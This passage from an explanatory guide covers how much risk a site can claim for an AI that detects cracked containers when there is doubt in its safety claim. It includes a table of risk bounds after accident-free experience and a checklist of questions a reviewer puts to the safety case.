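In *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025) apply the same reasoning to systems that must be extremely safe. They argue that early in a system's life, the risk one can reasonably claim is much higher than the figure regulators accept, and depends heavily on the chance that the accepted figure is wrong. Strigini (2025) gives a hypothetical example in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*. If 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000.

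Experience without accidents gradually reduces this bound, because a very bad system would probably have failed by then. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the example of an 80% confident claim that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. It takes 1,000 demands without an accident to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000. Applying their reasoning to the container AI, with 5% doubt in the claim of 1 in 1,000, gives:

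| Real cracked containers in a row with no AI miss | Time at 10 a year | Bound without a cap | Bound with a cap of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.05095 | 0.00145 |
| 10 | 1 year | 0.00281 | 0.00141 |
| 30 | 3 years | 0.00162 | 0.00135 |
| 100 | 10 years | 0.00119 | 0.00119 |

The cap helps most at the start, and after 100 containers it makes no visible difference. Strigini makes the same point about "backup claims" in general. A site could use this to plan its first year. If it cannot defend a cap, workers could examine every container by hand until the AI has found its first 10 or 30 real cracks. Planted cracks would provide results much faster, but they would not settle whether artificial cracks resemble real ones.

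Neither column ever reaches 0.001, because the site has claimed only what it requires, without the margin it needs. A claim of 1 in 2,000 with the same doubt and cap would give 0.000975 from the first day.

### Questions for the reviewer

A reviewer should look for the answers in the safety case itself, since the people who wrote it may leave. One bad answer should stop approval of the use as proposed, but the site may still be able to use the AI in a more limited way, for instance while workers continue to examine every container. Adelard says the risks may make AI infeasible in some safety-critical uses. It also warns against assuming that an operator will step in when an output is plausible but wrong, so the reviewer should ask whether the operator would.

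| Claim | Question | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|---|
| Required | How does the definition of a miss follow from the way harm happens? | It came from the supplier's accuracy target |
| Required | Which safeguards does the AI's limit depend on? | One that nobody has tested on the AI's own errors |
| Required | Who would notice a wrong output that looks right? | "The operator", with no trial to show it |
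| Initial | Would a bad AI probably have passed this trial too? | Yes, or nobody has worked it out |
| Initial | Had the developers seen the test cases? | There is no record |
| Initial | Is the version on the line the one that passed? | The supplier has updated it since |
| Continued | How much harm could happen before the site noticed a change? | More than the budget allows |
| Continued | Who can stop the line, and have they practised it? | Nobody can without asking the production manager |
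| Continued | What result would make the site withdraw the AI? | Nobody has named one |
| All three | Do the requirement, trial and monitors count the same failures under the same conditions? | No, and nothing in the case justifies the difference |
| Top-level | What is the strongest argument against this case, and who looked for it? | Nobody outside the team that wrote the case |
| Top-level | If the main claim is false, how bad could the AI be? | "The claim is true" |
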